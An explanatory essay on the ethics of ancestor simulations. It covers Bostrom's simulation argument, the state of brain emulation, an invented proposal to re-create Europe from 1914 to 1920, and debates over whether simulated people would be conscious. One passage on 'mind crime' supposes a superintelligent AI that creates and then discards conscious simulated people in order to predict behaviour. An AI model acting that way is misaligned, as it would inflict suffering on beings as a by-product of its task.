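# The ethics of ancestor simulations that re-create historical suffering

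## Ancestor simulations and the question they raise

An ancestor simulation is a computer re-creation of past people and their world, or of a variation on them, in enough detail that the people might be conscious. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), which used it for a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind. The simulator is the person, institution or civilization that runs the simulation. If the simulated people are conscious, a simulator who re-creates a famine makes some of them starve. This moral problem is the same at any size, so the term also fits smaller simulations that cover one city or a few years.

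Familiar ways of representing the past carry no such risk. A soldier in a strategy game set in 1914 is a picture and a handful of numbers, and he dies when one of those numbers reaches zero. Actors in a war film only pretend to suffer and die. A statistical model of an epidemic may track millions of deaths, but it contains only rates, totals and perhaps a line of data for each patient. An ancestor simulation, however, would compute what goes on inside each person's head, including the processes that accompany fear and pain in a living brain. A simulated person is someone whose mind the simulation produces and who has no body outside it, so they cannot leave the way a visitor can by taking off a virtual-reality headset.

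Lifelike behaviour does not settle whether there is a mind behind it. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines a simulation as a model that matches a brain's outputs by whatever means work, and an emulation as one that matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. A brain emulation is therefore a program that reproduces the workings of a particular brain in fine detail, for example synapse by synapse (a synapse is a junction where one nerve cell passes signals to another). The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but it would most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report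 that there was none. Under these definitions, "ancestor simulation" is a misnomer, since its inhabitants would have to be emulations or something close to them.

The diary also shows why the definition has to allow for variations. A soldier who died in 1916 left some letters and perhaps a photograph, but no brain scan. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a diary holds far less information than is needed to specify its writer's brain. Anyone who re-created the soldier from his papers would have to invent most of him, and the result might be a conscious man who only resembled the original.

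### Minds, scenery and computing power

Whether a program of this kind would produce a mind or just a very detailed description of one depends on substrate independence, the view that a mind can run on any material, silicon included, that carries out the right processes. Bostrom assumes this view, though he admits that it is not entirely uncontroversial. He needs only the claim that a computer would have experiences if it replicated the processes of a human brain finely enough, for instance at the level of individual synapses. This is weaker than claiming that anything which talks and acts like a human being is conscious. Neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors clearly matter to thinking and learning, but on Bostrom's assumption they affect experience only through their influence on the brain's computations, so a program that got that influence right could leave out the molecules. Someone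 who believes that only living tissue can feel will reject substrate independence, and will see the ethics of ancestor simulations as only a question of expense and decency.

A simulator can model the world in much less detail than the people in it. It could omit the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form, and fill in the microscopic world only when somebody looks through a microscope. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, compares this with video games, which typically draw only what a player can see. If a simulated person noticed a flaw, the simulator could edit the discovery out of that person's brain, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Most of the computing would therefore go into the brains, where any suffering would occur, so simplifying the surroundings would not reduce that suffering.

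Bostrom estimates that simulating a human brain takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. Simulating a great many brains over many years is far beyond present machines, so he assigns ancestor simulations to a posthuman civilization, meaning one that has acquired most of the technology that physical law and limits on material and energy allow. Such a civilization could turn planets into computers. Bostrom cites a rough figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, and calculates that it could simulate the entire mental history of humankind by using less than a millionth of its computing power for one second. If these figures are even roughly right, lack of computing power would not stop a posthuman civilization from running ancestor simulations, and it would need some other reason not to run them.

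### The simulation argument

Bostrom's purpose in 2003 was to work out what these possibilities imply about us. He argued that at least one of three things is true:

- Almost no civilizations at our level of development survive to become posthuman.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations in significant numbers.
- Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations, and so, almost certainly, do we.

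Suppose that a fair share of civilizations become posthuman and that a fair share of those run ancestor simulations. Each could run an enormous number, so simulated people would vastly outnumber the people of the original histories. Someone who could not tell from the inside which group they belonged to should then conclude that they are probably simulated. Bostrom gives a formula for the fraction of people who are simulated.

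The simulation argument differs from the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation. A person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis by holding that civilizations die out before they can run ancestor simulations or choose not to run them. Bostrom gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" but declines to name a number. He says that many people who accept the argument find it obvious which of its three alternatives is true, but they disagree about which one.

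Widespread abstention is the alternative that could have a moral explanation. Bostrom speculates that advanced civilizations might all come to recognize an ethical prohibition on ancestor simulations because of the suffering they inflict on their inhabitants. But he is not sure that creating a human race is wrong, given that most of us think it good that ours exists. He also notes that a shared conviction would not be enough, since one rich dissenter could run a great many simulations. The civilization would also need the means to enforce a ban. Posthumans could also abstain for reasons unrelated to ethics, because they might learn nothing from such simulations or have more efficient ways of amusing themselves.

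The literature that followed has dealt less with what a simulator owes the people inside a simulation than with whether we are in one. Most of the twenty or so works in Bostrom's index of the debate, *The Simulation Argument*, are about whether we are simulated, or what would follow for science, religion or conduct if we were. Jenkins's *Historical Simulations* and Dainton's *Innocence Lost* are exceptions, with the ethics of simulation among their stated topics. Greene's *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* concludes that we should not create ancestor simulations, but its reason is that doing so might get our own world shut down.

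### How far brain emulation has come

Nobody can yet build an ancestor simulation, or emulate a single human brain. An emulation requires a map of how the neurons connect, recordings of how they behave, and a computer model that combines the two. Mapping of the human brain has barely begun. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the largest piece imaged finely enough to show synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and people had fully checked 104 neurons among its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A whole brain has 86 billion neurons. The largest complete map by number of neurons belongs to a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections in its brain and nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026), who describe this map in *A connectomics milestone*, call modelling the human brain "out of reach". Recordings lag behind maps. As of 2025, no team had recorded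 more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

A wiring map also leaves out much of what makes a brain work. It gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not the exact strength and delay of each connection or the electrical properties of the cells, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). Modellers guess these values or fit them. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a virtual fly, in which about 140,000 simplified neurons steer a simulated body that walks, grooms itself and eats. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) acknowledges that learning, hormonal change and internal states are largely missing. In response, Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team made a deliberately absurd model, training a network with a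 worm's wiring to walk a fly's body. Eon's head of engineering then agreed that the company's virtual fly was not a full copy of a real fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Brunton's result is a good reason to distrust lifelike movement as evidence of what is happening inside a simulated brain.

When hobbyists connected the new fly map to video games in September 2026, one onlooker raised a small version of the ethical complaint, suggesting that they were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

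Larger models exist, but they rest on less detailed knowledge. Researchers used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, as Dueweke (2025) reported for the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle. But Zanichelli and colleagues find that a shortage of data severely limits such models, however large the computer. Stanford University has begun a different kind of "digital brain", which the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes as a predictive model built from brain scans of volunteers who watch, listen and describe what they experienced. Scientists plan to collect the data over five years, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes open questions about the model's usefulness and feasibility. Scans taken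 from outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons, so even a completely successful model would be a simulation in the strict sense, not an emulation of any person.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) reports that scientists expect full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years and of a human brain in a few decades. Neuroscientists at large are more cautious. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists in the autumn of 2024, whose median estimates were about 2045 for a worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, so the dates are a rough guide to opinion in the field. They also concern one brain at a time, whereas an ancestor simulation needs a population.

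### An invented proposal

No real proposal exists, so this section uses an invented one. Once the technology is available, a research institute applies for permission to re-create Europe, person for person, from the start of 1914 to the end of 1920. It wants to run the simulation a thousand times with small variations to learn why the First World War began and whether anyone could have avoided it. In one run, the driver of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's car does not take the wrong turning in Sarajevo, and in another, a telegram reaches Vienna a day early. These are variant runs, which start from a past situation and then unfold differently. If the institute ran the same program twice from the same starting state, with nothing changed, the second run would be an exact replay, in which every mental state matches one that has already occurred.

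The application requires little computing power by Bostrom's figures. Simulating about 450 million people for seven years would take between 10^31 and 10^34 operations per run, counting only the brains. All thousand runs would take his planet-sized computer at most a hundred-thousandth of a second.

The period the institute wants to re-create includes the trenches, the influenza of 1918, the German army's shooting of Belgian civilians and the pogroms in Ukraine. It also includes weddings, harvests and several hundred million people who survived. Europe's contact with the rest of the world creates another problem. The institute proposes to fill the other continents with shadow people, Bostrom's term for figures that a simulator models only well enough to convince everyone else, and that are assumed to have no experiences. The application does not explain what happens when an Indian infantryman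 lands at Marseille in September 1914 and starts talking to the French.

A reviewer has to recommend that the authorities grant the application, refuse it or attach conditions. To do that, the reviewer needs answers to these questions:

1. What would the institute, or anyone else, gain from re-creating the past, and does that purpose require the suffering? A run that stopped in August 1914 might tell a historian of diplomacy most of what there is to know.
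2. Would the people inside feel anything? If they would, how much suffering does each run add, and does an exact replay add any?
3. Could knowledge about the causes of a war, or the good years in the simulated lives, justify causing that suffering to people who cannot agree to it beforehand?
4. Would the answer change if the aim were a resurrection simulation, one that recovers dead people in order to give them further life?
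5. How much of the suffering could the institute remove by design, and what would it owe to the people inside while a run continues? The application ends each run in December 1920. That is termination, the permanent end of a simulation and of every life in it.
6. Who could forbid or restrict such projects, and would the prohibition hold?
7. If civilizations commonly run ancestor simulations, what should the reviewer conclude about the world in which the application arrived?
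8. Does that conclusion give the reviewer a further reason to approve the project, or to refuse it?

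## Why anyone would re-create the past, and whether the suffering would have to be included

In December 2001 a correspondent asked Bostrom why posthumans would run ancestor simulations. Bostrom suggested curiosity, art, nostalgia, the wish to "step into the past" and play a famous person, the study of other courses history might have taken, and a home for people who are ill or have uploaded their minds. In 2006 Jenkins proposed two further uses, testing new forms of AI and backing up civilization in dangerous times. Other writers have since added military planning and the prediction of human behaviour by a superintelligent AI. Some people would also want to bring back the dead.

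Almost none of these purposes requires suffering for its own sake. Most require simulated people to behave as the originals would have, and a few require them to be conscious. If an unfeeling model could produce the same behaviour, the suffering would be unnecessary. Bostrom doubts we can count on this, since it is not obvious that anything could behave exactly like a human being without having experiences. So a reviewer has to ask how closely the behaviour must match for each purpose, because a model that nobody suspects of feeling anything could produce a rough match much more easily than an exact one.

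### Research and military planning

A historian who wants to know whether a war was avoidable needs simulated statesmen who decide as the real ones would have in situations they never faced. This standard is demanding, and historians can't confirm from archives that a model meets it. But it applies only to what the simulated statesmen decide, not to what they feel.

Scholars can already explore some counterfactual history without simulating people. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes experiments in which scholars withhold all knowledge of a writer or an event from a language model, have it generate new texts, and compare these with the books that exist. They could ask what science fiction might have been without Ursula Le Guin, or how American novels would have developed around 2008 without the Great Recession. But the method produces only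 texts, and a historian of the First World War wants to see what armies and cabinets would have done.

The philosopher Bradford Saad suggests in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that researchers could run many variations of the twenty-first century and count how many include a nuclear war, or how often a climate disaster leads to a war or a pandemic. Precise estimates would require many runs. If war breaks out in 70% of runs, a sample of a hundred gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and a sample of a thousand gives about three. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, so if the simulated people are conscious, about four times as many of them would experience a war.

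Some research on catastrophes doesn't require simulated people, though. Saad cites a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who simulated the effect of nuclear war on the world's food supply and estimated that a large war between the United States and Russia would kill five billion people. Their model had to represent the food supply accurately, but it contained no simulated people who could go hungry.

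Psychologists have reason to prefer simulated subjects for studies that would distress human volunteers. *From ChatGPT to DeepSeek* (2025) recommends simulations with language models for such studies, and mentions the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971. But this avoids distress only if the simulated subjects feel nothing, and a simulation detailed enough to be a person would be distressed too.

Military planners would want to know when a garrison surrenders, or whether a bombed city turns against its own government. They might re-create past wars because only those have known results to check a model against. Fear strongly affects these outcomes, so a good model has to include what fear makes people do. If a table of surrender rates gave the same forecast, planners would presumably use that instead. Forecasts can also be dangerous. In one of Saad's scenarios, a regional power in 2125 concludes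 from its wargames and economic models that it should strike first, and the result is a nuclear war.

### Entertainment, nostalgia and backups

A game only has to convince its players, so it can be inaccurate wherever they won't notice. Saad starts with *StarCraft II* and *Civilization*, strategy games in which dozens of simulated fighters die in a typical round. These fighters are presumably not conscious, but he sees no guarantee that later ones won't be, and players might never find out if they were. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin warn of a moral catastrophe if people come to see digital minds the way they now see minor characters in computer games.

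In *The Ethics of a Simulated Universe* (Utopia or Dystopia, 2013), Rick Searle imagines someone in the far future who is fascinated by the American Civil War and wants to live through the Battle of Gettysburg. This visitor might choose to feel pain himself. But Searle sees no reason why the simulated people around him should really feel the whip or the surgeon's saw, since convincing screams would be enough for the visitor's purpose.

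Harming real victims for its own sake is the only purpose that clearly fails if the suffering is left out. Saad treats people who want this as a separate danger, because simulations would let them create far more victims than they could find in the outside world and would make the crime easier to hide.

People who re-create the past out of nostalgia would be more selective. Someone who longs for the Vienna of 1913 wants the cafés and the opera, and would probably leave out the tuberculosis. A simulation motivated by personal regret would have to be more accurate. Lyons (2013), in *Abolition and the Simulation Argument*, mentions acquaintances who might run a simulation to see where different choices at important moments in their lives would have led. They would need close copies of the people who mattered to them, and anyone who wanted to know whether a marriage would have lasted might have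 to simulate years of unhappiness.

Saad describes refuges that would serve as a backup of civilization, where digital minds wait out a nuclear war or a pandemic and then rebuild. He adds that a civilization of unconscious machines would arguably be as bad as extinction, so consciousness matters in itself for this purpose. But the refuge needs people with practical skills, such as running a power station, and making them live through the Battle of the Somme would not help them rebuild.

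### Prediction by a superintelligent system

An AI might re-create people for reasons unrelated to the past. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "mind crime" for moral harm that takes place inside an AI's computations. The Alignment Forum gives the example of an AI that tries to predict human behaviour by simulating people in such detail that the simulations are conscious. It puts them through the scenarios it is testing, then discards them.

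Arbital's *Mindcrime* compares models of people to models of an aeroplane. A rough model of an aeroplane needs only its approximate shape, its mass and the power of its engines. A model good enough for engineers has to compute the flow of air over the wings, and as its predictions improve, its computations look more like a simulated flight. Similarly, the best available model for predicting a frightened man's behaviour might do much of what his brain does.

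Saad thinks that a superintelligent system might run historical simulations to get better at predicting human behaviour and historical trends, and that it might wrongly classify the people in them as unconscious. It would make the simulations as accurate as its computers allowed, and the suffering would be a by-product. An equally accurate predictor without feelings would work just as well, but the system would have no reason to look for one unless its designers had given it that reason.

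### What the 1914 to 1920 project needs

The institute's main question is what caused the war, and the crisis of July 1914 depended on decisions by a few hundred monarchs, ministers, generals and diplomats. What a private felt at Verdun in 1916 has no bearing on that question. A run that stopped in August 1914 would leave out the trenches but still include the illnesses and infant deaths of an ordinary year.

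Historians could use a simulation of the later years to answer other questions. The spread of influenza in 1918 depended on crowded camps, troopships and who met whom, all of which an epidemic model can represent with rates of contact. It is harder to say whether the French mutinies of 1917 could have ended the war early. The men who refused to attack were exhausted and afraid, and had stopped believing that attacks would succeed. A rule that a division disobeys after a certain level of losses might reproduce the mutinies that happened. But the historian is asking about conditions that never occurred, for which the rule is only a guess. This is the institute's best reason to model fear in detail. Even so, the finding would be about what the soldiers did, and the historian would learn the same thing from an unfeeling model if it showed the same divisions revolting in the same week.

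Suppose the institute wanted to know what shell shock was like. It would learn this mostly from what the simulated soldiers said and wrote, and an unfeeling model that produced the same words would provide the same evidence. To take readings from inside the simulated brains, however, the institute would have to simulate the processes that accompany fear, and if substrate independence is true, this would also create the fear. Such readings might be useful to a neurologist but not to a historian of the war's causes.

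If the institute used full emulations, it could not simply switch off their pain. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) argues that building an emulated person, Emma, with a disabled pain centre would probably impair her ability to function. Soldiers altered in this way would also fight differently, which would spoil the experiment.

Full emulations would not make the results as accurate as they look either, since the institute would have to invent most of its soldiers' minds. Modelling an invented mind synapse by synapse adds detail but no evidence about the man who fought. At best the institute would simulate plausible Europeans, and it would need to show that simpler models of them could not answer its question. Searle objects more generally that if researchers must build an entire world to find out what would have happened, either the outcome was an accident or they do not understand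 the process. The first possibility is not a problem for the institute, which would welcome a finding that the war was an accident.

### How likely conscious simulations are

Saad put rough numbers on the prospect in 2023. He gave a probability of about 60% that large-scale simulations with conscious minds will become feasible, provided that nothing halts technological progress in the next century. "Large-scale" here means at least tens of thousands of interacting minds. If they do become feasible, he estimated the chances as follows, counting a few thousand such simulations as wide use:

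- People run them widely without believing that they contain conscious minds: about 40%.
- People run them widely on purpose: about 60%.
- Nobody runs them widely: about 25%.

These add up to 125% because the first two can both come true. One group might run conscious simulations knowingly while another does so by mistake, or two groups running the same simulation might disagree about whether anyone in it is conscious. The last figure leaves a 75% chance of wide use of at least one sort, so the overlap must be 25%. Saad's numbers imply a 35% chance of deliberate use only, 15% of mistaken use only, 25% of both and 25% of neither. Multiplying the 75% by the 60% chance of feasibility gives an overall chance of about 45% that such simulations become common.

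These are one philosopher's estimates, and they cover much more than ancestor simulations. They would include a virtual office full of emulated workers, for example, so the chance that anyone widely re-creates the past must be lower.

Newer forecasts concern conscious computers in general. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The respondents' median estimates were 90% that computers with subjective experience are possible in principle, 73% that someone will eventually create them and 50% that this will happen by 2050. They considered brain simulations the type most likely to be capable of experience, at 88%, but gave them only a 15% chance of coming first, compared with 50% for machine-learning systems. Asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system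 built by 2040, they expected that ten years later humans would have created about 37% of digital minds on purpose, though individual answers ranged from almost none to almost all. On the same assumption, a fifth of those who answered expected the minds' overall welfare to be negative.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. The differences between groups are a reason to take this warning seriously, since the median estimate for 2040 was about 50% among specialists in digital minds and 15% among the seven professional forecasters.

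Other surveys also find that many people take the possibility of conscious AI seriously. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) reports a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, in which median estimates of the chance that AI will have subjective experience by 2034 were 25% to 30%. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, in which 39% of respondents said that some future AI systems will be conscious and 6% said that some current ones are. The question had no option for undecided respondents. But a society could build conscious computers without ever using them to re-create its ancestors.

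### Reasons to expect no ancestor simulations

Bostrom's non-moral explanation is that posthumans might lose the desire to run ancestor simulations, because they would have nothing to learn from them and could get pleasure more efficiently by directly stimulating the brain's reward centres. He notes that this would be a large change from humans, many of whom would run an ancestor simulation if they had the resources.

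Saad gives reasons to doubt the scientific half of Bostrom's point. Even a superintelligent system has limited computing power and could not work out the course of a society from fundamental physics. It would need approximations, and simulations are often good ones. But intelligence also makes it easier to find an approximation without people in it, so Bostrom's point is stronger against conscious simulations than against simulations in general.

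David Pearce, a philosopher who wants humanity to abolish suffering throughout the living world, argues on his website HedWeb that descendants who had achieved this would never bring suffering back. He thinks running an ancestor simulation sounds appealing only when described blandly, and that the idea stops being plausible when the description includes re-creating Auschwitz, slavery and the burning of witches. He also argues that because computing power is finite, a civilization able to create worlds full of happy people would have to forgo some of those worlds to create ours. Finally, he expects greater intelligence to include a deeper understanding of what others feel, and finds it inconceivable that anyone who knew what burning alive is like would inflict it.

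Lyons argues only that if a society embraced Pearce's philosophy, it would be morally bound not to simulate our era, because an accurate copy would have to include the wars and the torture. This is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether any society will embrace the philosophy.

Pearce's arguments do not quite establish the stronger claim he needs. His argument about the computing resources a simulation would use applies to a civilization that wants to create as much happiness as possible. It is weaker for a historian who wants an answer and needs only a tiny share of one computer. As for empathy, understanding pain makes cruelty by oversight less likely, but it does not guarantee concern, since a skilled torturer also understands pain very well.

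Pearce considers the reply that we may be unable to understand posthuman motives. If so, he says, we have no grounds for thinking ancestor simulations at all likely, since they are an idea of early twenty-first-century humans and only one of an immense range of things posthumans might do. That is fair, but the same ignorance would undermine his own prediction that posthumans will be compassionate.

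### Whether one actor would be enough

Any prediction about what a civilization would want has to account for members who want something else, such as Bostrom's rich dissenter. Saad expects that once simulations take few resources to run, small groups will create many of them unless control is close to universal. He puts the probability of a ban that humans enforce everywhere at only about 5%.

Arithmetic supports Saad. If ten million people could run an ancestor simulation, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that nobody would is about 1 in 22,000. Pearce's best answer is that the chances would not be independent. If a civilization had redesigned all its members' motives in the same way, the chance that any of ten million people would run a simulation might be no higher than the chance for a single person.

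Much also depends on how much computing power a single actor could have. Bostrom cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube (excluding cooling and power supply) that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. By Bostrom's figures for the brain, this machine would need between 300 and 300,000 years to run the institute's Europe once. Simulating a village of a thousand people for a year would take it between an hour and five weeks. One curious or cruel person with such a machine could therefore re-create a massacre, but simulating a continent at war would take resources that others might notice.

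Searle thinks that a civilization that cannot stop its members from running simulations it considers deeply wrong would not last, because it probably could not stop them from using destructive technologies either. The survivors would therefore be societies with effective control over their members. But an ancestor simulation does no damage outside the computer, so a civilization could survive by closely watching weapons and pathogens without ever learning to detect suffering inside a private machine.

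A compassionate civilization could also re-create historical suffering by mistake. Pearce suggests that curious posthumans could simulate their ancestors' behaviour as we simulate the weather, without creating anyone who suffers, and he doubts that digital computers can be conscious. A civilization that shared his doubts, and believed it had abolished suffering, could run very detailed simulations of 1916 with a clear conscience. If it was wrong about consciousness, the people in those simulations would suffer.

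## Whether the simulated people would suffer, and how much suffering a run would add

No instrument detects consciousness, so a doctor judges whether a patient is in pain by what the patient says and does, and assumes that similar bodies have similar feelings. A re-created infantryman would say and do the same things as a real one, but he would have no body. A reviewer therefore has to rely on a theory of what produces experience. Functionalists hold that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever they are made of. Their opponents think that something else about a brain matters too, and that a computer would lack it.

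### The case that they would be conscious

Nobody understands how a silicon chip could produce experience. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) replies that nobody understands how neurons do it either, and that we know of no difference in principle between the two. This only removes a reason to doubt that chips could produce experience. To argue that they could, he imagines replacing a brain piece by piece, a thought experiment he first published in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995).

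In a thought experiment, Dave is watching a loud, colourful basketball game while surgeons replace his neurons one by one with silicon chips, until his whole brain is silicon. Each chip responds to every input exactly as its neuron did, so Dave's behaviour never changes and he goes on saying that the players' shirts are bright red. If the final silicon system feels nothing, Dave's experience must have disappeared during the replacement.

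If Dave's experience vanished at a single step, one neuron would make the difference between a vivid basketball game and nothing at all. If it faded instead, then halfway through he would see a tepid pink and hear a distant rumble while sincerely insisting that the game was bright and loud. He would be rational, and every part of his brain would be doing its usual job, yet he would be wrong about almost everything he was experiencing. Chalmers finds both outcomes very hard to believe and concludes that the experience stays throughout. He says that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on organization. If consciousness does too, a good enough simulation of a conscious brain is conscious.

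Searle, another philosopher, describes a more frightening outcome, which Bostrom (2006) quotes in *Quantity of experience*. The patient goes blind and tries to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly say that he sees a red object. However, his panic would have to occur without changing any signal in his brain, which is at least as strange as the outcomes Chalmers rejects.

Mogensen (2025) gives a better reply in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*. Suppose that Dave's experience of the game is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, and that only a brain will do. "Brain" is a vague word, like "heap". After enough replacements, there is no fact about whether the mixture of cells and chips still counts as a brain, so there is no fact about whether Dave still has his vivid experience. He never has a duller experience instead, and no single replacement ends his experience.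 So someone who believes only living tissue can feel has a coherent answer to Chalmers. The argument gives no reason to share that belief, and Mogensen does not claim that it does.

The replacement argument also assumes chips that copy neurons perfectly. Chalmers acknowledges that such chips are impossible if neurons do something no program can compute. A synapse-level emulation would be an approximation in any case, and the argument supports its consciousness only if the approximation preserves whatever consciousness depends on. But the argument also applies to simulated people who are not copies of real ones. A soldier whom the institute invented from a few letters would have the organization of a brain that might have existed, and if Chalmers is right, he would feel what a person with that brain would have felt.

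### The case that they would not

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagines himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols with one another. People outside mistake his answers for a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, and adds that nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk.

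Searle also considered emulations, which follow the brain's workings rather than a set of rules about language. The University of St Andrews' *Objections and Responses* quotes his reply that a program which copies only the formal pattern of neurons firing leaves out the brain's causal powers. He allows that a machine with the same powers could think, perhaps even one with a different chemistry. But he does not identify those powers, so a reviewer cannot use his argument to check whether a given machine has them. The comparison with milk does not help either, because the two sides disagree about whether pain is more like milk or more like arithmetic.

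Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a physical system's power, as a whole, to constrain its own past and future states beyond what its parts would do separately. A quantity called phi measures this power. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, apply the theory to a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They argue that a simulated brain has only simulated phi, just as a simulated star does not bend the space around the computer. The real transistors do have some phi, but Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would divide into many tiny units with very little phi each. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example by Findlay and colleagues, in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure.

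On this theory, whether re-creating Verdun would hurt anyone depends on the hardware. Running the simulation on an ordinary computer would hurt nobody, but according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial silicon brain whose physical parts affected one another much as neurons do would be conscious in the same sense as we are. The institute would therefore have to tell the reviewer what kind of machine it meant to use.

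Many people find some of the theory's consequences hard to accept. For example, Tononi and Koch say that a light sensor connected to a single bit of memory has a trace of experience. They also concede that it is hard at present even to imagine a direct test of some of the theory's implications. Evidence from sleep and anaesthesia could make the theory more credible, but that evidence comes from brains, so the theory's claim about computers would still be an extrapolation.

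In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) try to specify what a simulation would need to be conscious. A climate model represents a storm only because someone reads its numbers as pressure and temperature. A system that really carries out a computation has physical states that would also change in the right way under other inputs, and those states affect the system whether or not anybody interprets them. If consciousness depends on this kind of causal organization, a machine with that organization is conscious, even if its owner calls it a simulation. Kanai and Ma do not claim that any existing computer qualifies. They argue that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulated brain has to name what is missing, as integrated information theory does. The remark that simulated water is not wet does not meet that requirement.

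Dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical facts, does not settle whether simulated people could have experiences. Chalmers, a dualist, calls his position "nonreductive functionalism". He thinks that a complete physical description leaves experience out, but that experience occurs wherever a certain organization does, which could include a simulation. A dualist who believes that souls come only with human bodies would conclude that simulated people have no experiences.

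### Which of them would matter morally

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers gives the example of an intelligence agency that simulates people with complete brains to study how they react to torture. He says this is horrific if those people are conscious and perhaps acceptable if they are not. To test whether consciousness is what matters morally, he describes a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", the philosophers' term for beings that closely resemble humans but have no experiences. Most people he has polled would save the human.

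Chalmers then asks whether we may kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. He answers no, because he believes that a full simulation of a human is conscious much as we are. Someone might object that people in the outermost world count for more, or that people in a short simulation count for less. In reply, he suggests imagining that we are the simulated ones. Few of us would then agree that our simulators may kill five of us to save one of their own.

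Many philosophers, from Jeremy Bentham to Peter Singer, have held that a being matters only if it can suffer or enjoy things. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines a Vulcan, a stricter version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*, that sees, thinks and pursues goals such as advancing science but never feels pleasure or pain. He thinks it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour on the way to work. In a later article, *Sentience and Moral Status*, he adds an argument about humans whose feelings are extremely faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is odd that losing the last trace of feeling should make a life worthless. If they matter less, then people with a narrow emotional range count for less than others, which he also calls monstrous.

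The philosopher Declan Smithies objects that this view includes too many beings. He describes a blob on the ocean floor that occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else, and judges that nothing could make its life better or worse. Chalmers says he is unsure about the blob but more confident about beings that consciously think, as a Vulcan does.

Faithful copies of the soldiers of 1916 would have the soldiers' feelings, so they would matter on either view. The disagreement would therefore not affect the institute's present plan, but it would affect one amended to remove those feelings. A reviewer who counted only suffering would count no harm to a continent of Vulcans, even though they would all die when the run ended in December 1920.

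### Re-creations that already exist

Researchers have already re-created wars with language models. *War and Peace (WarAgent)* (2023) describes a simulation of the world wars in which the characters are countries. The researchers varied the event that triggers the First World War to see whether war would have broken out without the shooting in Sarajevo. This is close to the institute's own question. In *BattleAgent*, Lin, Hua and colleagues (2024) simulated individuals. They re-created the battles of Crécy, Agincourt, Poitiers and Falkirk with commanders and 30 soldiers, gave each soldier a background and a personality, and recorded his injuries, emotions and state of mind during the battle. They aimed partly to recover the experience of ordinary men whom the chronicles ignore.

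Nothing in the program corresponds to an archer's brain, although Lin and colleagues call this "emulation". A language model writes what a frightened archer might say, and it can write for all thirty soldiers, much as a novelist writes a whole regiment. Anyone who suspects that somebody is conscious here should therefore ask whether the model is, rather than the archers.

Digital duplicates of Holocaust survivors, which museums use to let visitors ask a witness questions, are even further from an ancestor simulation. In the best-known versions, software picks the most suitable reply from many hours of recorded interviews. Critics worry about whether the survivor agreed to every later use, what the family would think, and whether visitors will mistake an edited or generated answer for testimony. These worries are serious, but none of them concerns pain felt by the figure on the screen, so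 resolving them would not help the reviewer assess a simulated person who could feel pain.

### The size of the total

Bostrom estimates the computing needed to simulate all of human history by multiplying 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. He gives a total of 10^33 to 10^36 operations, but the product is about 15 times larger, from 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37. His planet-sized computer, which performs 10^42 operations per second, would therefore need up to 15 millionths of a second. The error doesn't undermine his argument, which he says holds even if the estimate is off by several orders of magnitude.

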